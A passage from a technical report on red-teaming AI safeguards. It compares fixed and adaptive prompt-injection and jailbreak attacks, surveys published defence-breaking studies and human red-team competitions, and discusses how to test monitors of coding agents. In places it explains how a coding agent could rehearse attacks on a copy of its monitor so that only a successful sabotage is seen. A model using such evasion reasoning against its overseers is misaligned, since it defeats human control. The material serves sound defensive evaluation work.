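The model had not changed, so the old attacks had made it look much safer than it was. The red teamers measured success on user tasks they had kept aside, so they had not simply fitted the new attacks to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, which the team had not used to develop them. The figures of 11% and 81% apply only to the office workspace and this one model, but they show that an old script can greatly understate how vulnerable a model is. Adding the new attacks to the suite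 would fix the problem only until developers trained their models to resist those too.

### One attempt or many

CAISI also tested how repeated attempts affect the success rate of attacks. It used five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and rose to 80% when CAISI attempted each attack 25 times.

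The rise is smaller than the average success rate implies. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Even a 10% chance per attempt would give the attacker a success in 93% of cases. The 80% figure therefore suggests that in some cases the attack had almost no chance, however often CAISI repeated it, and an attacker would need a different one. Testers who run a script once per case will underestimate a persistent attacker, but they will overestimate one if they calculate the effect of repetition from the average rate.

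CAISI warns that the 57% average also hides large differences between the five tasks. Attacks that tried to make the agent download and run a malicious program often succeeded and could do serious damage. Large-scale theft of the user's data succeeded less often but would do far more harm than an unwanted email.

### Defences fitted to the suite

A public attack suite can end up in a model's training data. Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo's code, so a developer could train a model on its attacks deliberately, or include them by accident when collecting text from the web. The model might then learn little more than to recognise the template's wording. An outsider who saw only a low attack success rate could not tell whether the model had done this or had learned to resist attacks more generally.

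The same thing can happen without any training. Suppose a team tries 40 versions of a filter on AgentDojo and keeps the one with the best score. Some of the improvement will come from features that help only against AgentDojo's attacks, even if the team is honest. Croce and colleagues worried about this with AutoAttack, which is one reason they invite people to submit results from custom attacks.

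Some defences suit a particular script from the start. Debenedetti and colleagues tried one that repeats the user's request to the agent each time the agent uses a tool. They call it a reasonable defence against their template but doubt that it would withstand an attack written to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues later defeated several other defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

Testers can slow this process by keeping attacks secret. Inspect Evals notes that the better attacks from the US and UK institutes are not public. This protects their value as a test, but outsiders cannot rerun them. The DARPA organisers made a sensible compromise by releasing some attacks for development and the rest only when the test began.

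### What the author leaves out

A script includes only what its author thought of and had time to write. When CAISI extended AgentDojo, it added three dangers that the suite had not covered: running a program from an untrusted source, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently did what the attacker wanted in all three, which a perfect score on the original suite would not have ruled out.

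A defence's score also depends on the mix of test cases. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside material. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require the agent to read something, while the attacker wants it to send or change something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, so the defence cannot help. The defence would have scored worse on a suite with more such cases. They also point out that AgentDojo did not cover agents that carry out several tasks in a row without clearing their memory, where an injection from one task could affect a later one.

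This problem is harder for developers of monitors for coding agents. The Lincoln team could use transcripts of real intrusions on Air Force systems for some of its attacks, but engineers who write sabotaged code changes must rely mostly on their own ideas. If the agent uses a kind of sabotage they did not think of, the monitor will not have been tested on it before deployment.

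## Attackers that adapt to the defence

Whoever writes a fixed script has to guess what will work against defences that may not exist yet. An adaptive attacker first learns something about the actual defence, by studying its design or watching how it responds. Researchers call both approaches "adaptive", but a test result means something different depending on which one the attacker used.

### Two senses of "adaptive"

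An attack is defence-adaptive if its author designed it with knowledge of the particular defence. An attacker is iterative-adaptive if it revises its attacks between attempts based on the target's responses. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, call these "adapted" and "self-adaptive" attacks. They compare an attack to a device with knobs. Knowing the defence helps the designer choose which knobs to add, and the target's responses help the attacker set them.

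An attacker can be defence-adaptive without being iterative-adaptive, or the reverse. For example, an engineer might read the instructions of the monitor for coding agents, find a kind of change that they do not cover, and submit a single sabotaged change of that kind. This attack is defence-adaptive but involves no iteration. A program with no information about the monitor's design might instead submit a change, check whether the monitor flagged it, rewrite it and try again. This program is iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive, because nobody designed its attacks around the monitor.

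Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in only 23% of cases with the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the agent, so most of the gain came from revising the attack. These rates give a rough idea of how much each kind of adaptation can add. But Nasr and colleagues did not test an attacker that knew the design and had only one try. A coding agent would be in that position if it had read about its monitor and could not risk a failed attempt.

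### Image classifiers from 2018 to 2020

Researchers who study image classifiers learned early that they needed attacks that adapt to the defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of whose designers claimed they would withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The usual attacks follow the gradient towards an error, and these defences made the gradient wrong, random or too extreme to use. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them.

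Athalye and colleagues designed attacks around these obstacles and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed as "computationally impossible" a stronger attack that would account for more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices in their attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

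Another defence combined a new way of encoding colours with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images that an attacker has altered. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that another team's adversarial training achieved without the new encoding. The designers' own results had already pointed to a fault in their direct attack, because accuracy fell further, to 67%, when they built attacks on a different classifier and copied them over. A direct attacker has full access to the defence and can also use copied attacks, so it should do at least as well as they do unless its search has gone wrong.

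In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues explain that running the best existing attacks is not enough to test a new defence. Researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences, so they may fail against the new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. They ask designers to work out why existing attacks might fail and then build new ones that avoid the problem. They regard success against an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, and they warn designers not to test only with the attack they used in training. They also provide a long checklist of common mistakes and caution readers, in its first item, not to follow it mindlessly.

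According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that tested the ICLR defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

Designers took the advice. Almost none tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen below what the designers had reported. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to theirs.

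One of the thirteen defences looked so well tested that Tramèr and colleagues expected it to survive. It combines a classifier with a set of detectors, one for each kind of object. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector has to agree, or the system rejects the image. To pass off a picture of a dog as a cat, an attacker therefore has to fool both the classifier and the cat detector. The designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for every wrong answer, which wasted much of the small change it could make to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The designers' attack failed because they gave it the wrong goal, even though it was adaptive in both senses, since they knew their own defence perfectly and let the attack run for many steps.

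Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This claim is about defence-adaptive attacks, since computers had automated iterative attacks long before. A computer ran all of the team's attacks, but the team had to decide which part of each defence mattered and what the search should aim for. In Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' analogy, a person has to invent the knobs before a computer can set them.

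### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that by 2025 researchers were testing defences for language models less carefully than they had tested image classifiers a decade earlier. Most reused fixed lists of attacks or ran a general search program on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Three change the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter, and two depend on a secret.

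All the attacks in the study repeat the same four steps. The attacker *proposes* some candidate attacks, *scores* them by how the defended system responds, *selects* the most promising, and *updates* its method for producing the next candidates. The study used four families of attack, which carry out these steps differently:

| Family | Source of new candidates | What changes between rounds | Defences attacked |
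|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A calculation from the target's internals | The text of the attack | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model | That model's weights | 4 |
| Evolutionary search | A language model that sees earlier attempts and their scores | The pool of saved attempts | 8 |
| People | Entrants in a competition | The entrants' ideas | 8 |

Reinforcement learning produces a trained attacker, while the evolutionary search uses a prompted one. The search had up to 800 queries for each case. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would have given the search too little information.

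The defences performed far worse than their designers had reported. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded in 2% of cases against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist prompt injection, but the evolutionary search succeeded in 96%. Against two defences that change the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%, and against three of the four filters it exceeded 90%. The trained attacker succeeded in at least 98% of cases against three of its four targets.

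The fourth filter, PIGuard, did somewhat better. The attack success rate against it was 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and 49% with GPT-5 Mini. The search also succeeded in only 47% of cases against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, which marks text to separate trusted from untrusted content. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they have not shown this.

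The results for GPT-5 Mini also show that a fixed attack can make an ineffective defence look perfect. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence. A tester who added the filter PromptGuard and reran the attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the filter. The search succeeded in 75% of cases both with PromptGuard and without any defence.

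The contrast between 2% and 96% partly reflects the number of tries. The fixed attack gets one try per case, while the search needs only one success in up to 800 queries. A tester could measure how much adaptation itself contributes by giving a non-adaptive attacker the same query budget, such as hundreds of different stored attacks per case. Nasr and colleagues do not report such a comparison. However, the search seldom needed its full budget, and its median number of queries to a first success against MetaSecAlign was 37.

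Some attacks need a long training run, and stopping a test early can make a defence look stronger than it is. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden key to repeat and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injected instructions. The trained attacker's scores against this defence were uniformly low at first. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked, and its scores then rose steeply.

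An attacker that learns from a score may also raise it in ways that have little to do with the defence. In the test of StruQ, a defence meant to stop a model from obeying injected commands, the attacker had to make the target produce a particular phrase. It found that repeating a phrase many times makes a language model more likely to echo it. Nasr and colleagues treat this as an exploit of the scoring rule rather than as evidence about StruQ.

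These experiments automated part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do. The trained attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and the model that wrote attacks on MELON quickly found a strategy specific to that defence once it had MELON's paper and code. But people still chose which attack to run on each defence and wrote the scoring rules for the trained attacker. Later learned attackers such as GPT-Red may have automated more of this work.

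### Five hundred people against one search

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could revise their injections after watching the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether a defence was in place. This made them iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive, and they might have done better if they had known the details of each defence. The researchers recommend that companies give their red teams this information.

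Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the evolutionary search attempted, the participants together succeeded on all of them and the search on 69%. Nasr and colleagues take this as a sign that testers can't yet rely on automated methods alone.

But the comparison sets hundreds of people against a single run of one search program, with no restarts. The participants got credit for a scenario if any of them succeeded. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of success on a scenario, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report that the search's results varied a lot between runs, and they accept that several independent runs would probably have helped it significantly.

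A comparison with individuals is closer. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, and three volunteers are too few to represent skilled attackers.

The pooled result is still useful for judging the defences, because developers want to know whether anyone can get through. People succeeded in nine scenarios where the search did not, so a tester who used only the search would have underestimated how vulnerable these systems were. The result does not show that a skilled person is a better attacker than a search program, or that hiring one person would have found those nine weaknesses.

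### Google's tests of Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran the same attack methods with and without access to the defence. Their main comparison used Gemini 2.0 Flash without the extra protections that Google adds to the public version. In the test scenario, the user asks the agent to summarise a calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions to reveal the user's passport number. The attacker must write a single text that works across many conversations it has not seen. The success rate is the share of those conversations in which the agent leaks the number.

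Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks. In TAP, a language model writes and revises attacks along several branches and abandons the weak ones. In Actor-Critic, one model writes attacks and a second suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random text to an attack and keeps whatever helps. The team first ran each attack on the undefended model and reused the resulting attacks on models with one of eight defences. They then ran each attack directly on the defended models, which they call the adaptive version.

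The adaptive version did better in 15 of the 24 combinations and tied in one. Against Spotlighting, for example, Actor-Critic's success rate rose from 18.0% to 82.4%.

In the other eight combinations, the copied attacks did better. One defence uses a separate model to check whether the agent seems to be obeying instructions in the outside material. The best copied attack got past it 68.2% of the time, and the best adaptive attack only 14.8%. Against a filter for improbable text, the rates were 99.8% and 75.0%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gives the search for attacks poor guidance without removing the weakness, a problem Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers. A tester who ran only the adaptive attacks would have thought both defences safer than they were. A real attacker can also practise on an undefended model, so the tester should run both kinds of attack and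 report whichever does better.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that its own searches had produced. The team first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. But when the team ran TAP on Gemini 2.5 itself, TAP produced an attack that succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only the older attacks.

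The training helped in some ways. In a similar scenario with email, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the model may have become better at resisting attacks through tools it was trained on. In the calendar scenario, Beam Search's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero. But Google had used the same three attack methods to produce the training data, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how well the training protects against other methods.

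Combining the training with a separate defence worked better than either did alone. A warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that such a warning could interfere when a user does want to share private data. They also think it may work better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one action from the agent, than against a longer attack.

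### Jailbreak defences in 2026

More recent models have not removed the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested two defences against jailbreaks: Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules relevant to each request. They used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Their adaptive attackers, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, query the defended system and revise their prompts in light of its answers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the attack success rates were:

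| | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | 25.6% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor each stopped more than 60% of the stored attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama Guard 3 made almost no difference, and SafeHarbor stopped about one attack in twenty.

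The figures in the table depend on the model as well as the filter. With Kimi K3, Llama Guard 3 cut X-Teaming's success rate from 28.1% to 15.6%, but with GLM-5.2 it cut the rate only from 15.6% to 14.9%. Even without a defence, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also resisted AutoDAN-Turbo much better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

Le and colleagues promote a rival defence, which writes a new safety rule whenever a judge finds that an attack has succeeded and applies it to later requests. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it held the success rate of X-Teaming to 7.8% and that of AutoDAN-Turbo to 17.8%. Both attacks are older than the defence, so they were not designed around it. They are only iterative-adaptive, and an attacker who knew how the system writes and retrieves its rules might do better. The history of image classifiers gives good reason to wait for a test against such an attacker before relying on the 7.8%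 figure.

### Whether any defence could pass

A designer might object that an attacker with unlimited freedom to adapt will eventually defeat any defence. If every defence will fail the test, it cannot help a developer choose between them.

Some defences have done much better than others. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of adversarial training below what its designers had claimed. Tramèr and colleagues examined a second version of the defence with a detector for each kind of object, and cut its accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of search steps and restarting the search ten times lowered it by only about one more percentage point. In the Gemini tests, no attack succeeded more than 3.0% of the time against a classifier that compares the agent's response with the user's request and never sees the outside material.

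Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that make the agent plan before it reads any outside material, such as one that Debenedetti and colleagues tried. Attacks on these defences would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The defences suit only some tasks, and Nasr and colleagues suggest testing them on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

The objection also confuses freedom to adapt with unlimited power. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They ask attackers to stay within the threat model that the defence's designers state. If the designers of a monitor assume that the agent cannot edit the monitor's logs, the attacker may study the monitor for a year, but an attack that edits the logs does not count as defeating it. Critics can separately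 challenge whether the assumption is realistic.

Calling a defence "broken" is crude because it ignores how hard the attacker had to work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search by Nasr and colleagues took a median of 13 queries to find a successful attack when there was no defence. Spotlighting raised the median to 14 and PIGuard raised it to 46, so PIGuard made successful attacks harder to find, even though both defences failed in most cases.

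### Cost to break

A tester could therefore report how many queries, or how much money or working time, an attacker needs to defeat a defence. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left this out because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in a day. Shi and colleagues are more interested in cost because they think most defences can only make attacks harder and more expensive. They estimate that a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce. The attacker could reuse the text on many people, so the cost per victim would be tiny.

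The measured cost of defeating a safeguard is only an upper bound on what a good attacker would have to spend, since someone may find a cheaper attack. The cost may also fall quickly once a successful attack becomes public, so a developer who relies on it being high has to keep measuring it.

The median number of queries can mislead, because it covers only the cases in which the search succeeded. For PIGuard the median was 46, but in 29% of cases the search found no successful attack in 800 queries. A defence that stopped all but the easiest attacks might have a lower median and so look easier to break. Reporting the share of cases broken after 10, 100 and 800 queries would be more informative. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which the median does not show.

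A count of queries leaves out some of the effort an attack takes. In the calendar scenario, TAP used 4,320 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.0 but only 2,160 on Gemini 2.5, even though Google had trained the newer model to resist. But that training made Beam Search useless in the same scenario, so an attacker who knew only that method would have had to learn another.

A coding agent takes less risk by trying attacks on a copy of the monitor than on the live one. Suppose a better monitor raises the number of attempts needed from 13 to 46. With a copy to practise on, the agent needs only a little computing time for the extra 33 attempts, and the company sees only the attack that works. If the agent has to make every attempt on the live monitor, each failure gives the company a chance to catch it, and the better monitor may be enough to stop the attack.

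## Human red teams

Human red teams can adapt to a safeguard by studying its design and learning from failed attempts. Their success depends on who they are, what the organisers tell them, how long they have and what they stand to gain, so two teams may get very different results against the same safeguard.

### How an exercise runs

Organisers first have to find testers. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten security professionals through referrals, security communities and professional organisations, and asked them about their certificates and the vulnerabilities they had published. Microsoft finds outside testers through universities and regional experts, according to Siva Kumar (2026) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Formal qualifications can be a poor filter.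 The top performer in the early days of Arena, a public red-teaming platform run by the security company Gray Swan, was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

The participants then get a briefing, which states the goal and often lists things they must not do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used people, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some organisers asked only for bad behaviour of any kind, while others named one risk and divided it into categories. Feffer and colleagues argue that a briefing limits which harms participants can find, and that organisers should publish it with the results. If the briefing for a test of the coding-agent monitor mentions only security flaws, few participants will try faking a test result.

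Feffer and colleagues also measured the effect of wording, but used an AI attacker instead of people. They gave it instructions adapted from five human red-teaming exercises. It succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific, though human attackers may respond differently.

Access and time vary just as much. Exercises in the review lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Lin and colleagues gave each professional a prepared computer, an ordinary student's account on the network under test, and four days of access, and asked for at least ten hours of work. They paid each a flat $2,000. Other organisers offer prizes or appeal to people's wish to make AI safer.

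Someone then has to judge the results and decide who may see them. Lin and colleagues checked each report with the network's IT staff, who fixed every confirmed vulnerability before publication. Attacks on AI models are harder to handle because a developer may have no quick fix. The organisers of the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and the UK and US government institutes the full set. They published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on one openly available model and on none of the closed ones.

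### Expert teams, open competitions and bug bounties

A small expert team of a few chosen people with a set amount of time can measure what attackers of known skill can do with known access. The organisers can trust the team with confidential material, such as a monitor's instructions, so this format suits AI control well. But the result depends heavily on who is in the team. Most of Lin and colleagues' ten professionals found the same two vulnerabilities, while most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. A team of three would probably have missed many of these.

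Anyone may enter an open competition, and the best attackers win prizes. A competition tests models only against people who hear about it and have time to take part, although *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by one of Gray Swan's organisers, describes the aim as testing them against "essentially the whole world of red-teamers." Organisers also have to limit what strangers can see. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the public Arena offers only models with their guardrails in place. The company uses some models without guardrails in private arenas, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

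A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid weakness reported in a product. It covers the real system, including parts a test environment might leave out. However, the company usually hears only about successful attacks, so it cannot calculate an attack success rate. A year without reports may mean that the product is secure, that the reward is too small, or that few skilled people have looked. A bounty is also awkward to use for AI control, because outsiders do not normally have the agent's access. The company would have to let them submit code changes to a copy of the monitor.

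### The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran one of the largest open red-teaming competitions, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on AI agents, which ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. Participants tried to make the agents leak private information, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or adopt goals that conflicted with their rules. They could attack through the chat or through material the agent would read.

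More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to show every type of target behaviour. An AI judge gave quick verdicts, which participants could appeal to human experts.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues report a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because they divide by the number of user sessions, each of which could presumably contain several attempts. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so an agent that resists attacks from its user may still follow malicious instructions in a document.

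The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a test set and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios with 10 to 100 attempts. Human attacks can thus supply material for later scripted tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public competitions as sources of the attacks that the company uses to test new models.

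### The 2026 prompt injection competition

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported a smaller competition with a harder task. An injection had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. For instance, an agent sorting email might mark an urgent contract deadline as read and then give the user a normal-looking summary. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the answer.

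Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The competition had 41 scenarios, but the main results exclude four from a trial round. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the platform gave the models different false names for each person.

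Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

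The 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is an average over all attempts, including those by beginners and people testing hopeless ideas. At least one person succeeded against the model in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These shares matter more than the average per attempt to a developer who worries about the best attacker.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to this kind of attack, since real attackers would usually know less about the conversation. That is reasonable for less informed attackers of the same skill, but more skilled attackers could exceed the bound. The organisers asked for any extra filters to be turned off, so the results apply to the models and not to the full products.

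### Which attacks transfer

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. Of the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

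Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. It may also be that only the most skilled participants broke Claude Opus 4.5, and that their attacks were better in general. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have raised the transfer rates. Whatever the explanation, a tester who wants a strong set of stored attacks should collect them from the most robust system available. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this one-way pattern.

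If the pattern holds for monitors, a developer will learn little when a new monitor withstands attacks that defeated a much weaker one.

### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

Lin and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University and Gray Swan, compared their ten professionals with AI agents on a real university network of about 8,000 computers. The study concerns ordinary computer security rather than AI safeguards, but the people and agents had the same target and scoring. The agents included several existing ones and two versions of ARTEMIS, a new system in which a supervising model assigns work to other models. One version ran on GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models.

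Each valid vulnerability earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. It earned further points for how difficult it was to detect and exploit, with a deduction if the tester confirmed the weakness but did not exploit it. A selection of the results shows how the two parts combined:

| Rank of 15 | Attacker | Valid reports | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
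| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Professional 7 | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Scoring on severity alone would have changed the order at the top, putting Professional 4 first and Professional 1 fourth. Professional 1 had also studied the public part of the network before the official start. With only ten people and one scored run of each version, the study is too small to show whether agents or professionals are better in general.

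The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, but it came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional penetration tester. Their figures for the agents cover only the use of the models. A researcher also watched the agents at all times, and a member of the IT staff monitored the network. This supervision would add to the cost in practice.

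The professionals and ARTEMIS each missed vulnerabilities that the other found. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows computer through a web page, but both versions of ARTEMIS missed this because they had trouble with graphical interfaces. On an old server, the professionals gave up because their browsers couldn't open the login page, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

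The agents in this study are now out of date. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built. A repeat of the comparison might well rank several agents above every professional. The professionals' results are still useful as a record of how much skilled people differ and what they tend to overlook.

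### What people add

A person can change the task when the original plan looks unpromising. The best professionals often used one weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report what it had found and move on. In one case, it reported minor faults in a piece of software but missed a critical one. A person testing the coding-agent monitor might start by trying to hide a flaw in a program, then realise that the monitor never checks configuration files.

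People also notice weaknesses that nobody had listed. Chouldechova and colleagues consider manual red teaming critical for discovering new kinds of attack, even as automated methods spread. Once a person has found a new kind, a script or a model can easily repeat it.

Human testers are also good at judging whether a result makes sense. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid or duplicate reports, while every agent that submitted reports had at least one. In AI control, people can judge whether a sabotaged change would look normal to the colleague who has to approve it.

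A person who contributes no knowledge or ideas adds little to an AI system's performance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a team that gave its AI system only the original challenge text and did no better on that challenge than fully autonomous agents.

### Skill, stamina and prizes

Skill varies widely, even among professionals. Lin and colleagues' participants found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities each, and the time they spent actively typing did not predict how well they did. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of those groups, all the attacks came from one participant, a different person each time. If those four people had not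 taken part, the models might have looked noticeably safer. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a test was.

People also get tired, lose interest and forget promising leads. Professional 2 noted a server worth investigating and never returned to it, although other participants found a vulnerability there. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan has had to work hard to keep its community of about 15,000 people engaged. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

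Srivastava and colleagues list high cost, slow progress and difficulty in scaling up as the main drawbacks of manual red teaming. Competitions avoid some of the cost because most participants win little or nothing. The prize money in the 2026 competition came to about 15 cents per attempt, while the professionals' flat fee worked out at up to $200 an hour. However, a developer cannot run a competition after every change to a monitor.

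OpenAI's o3 was added late to the 2025 challenge, after participants had practised on the other models for weeks. Zou and colleagues warn that the late addition may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. To keep practice from skewing a comparison of two monitors, a tester could have half the team start with one monitor and half with the other, or use a new team for each.

Prizes affect what people look for. The 2025 challenge divided $171,800 among several leaderboards, some of which rewarded the number or speed of successes. A participant can climb these leaderboards by reusing one technique on the weakest models. The organisers also rewarded the first person to break a model, which gives people a reason to try the difficult ones. Bug bounties typically pay much more for critical weaknesses. Lin and colleagues gave extra points for difficulty to discourage participants from collecting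 only easy finds.

Counting successes can mislead readers in the same way. In the 2026 competition, successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so people could add to the total by making small changes to an attack that already worked. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that the supply of weaknesses is endless. Testers would learn more by paying for distinct weaknesses and reporting how many were found.

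### People standing in for a model

In a test of AI control, human red teamers have to imitate the AI agent, which may behave quite differently from any person.

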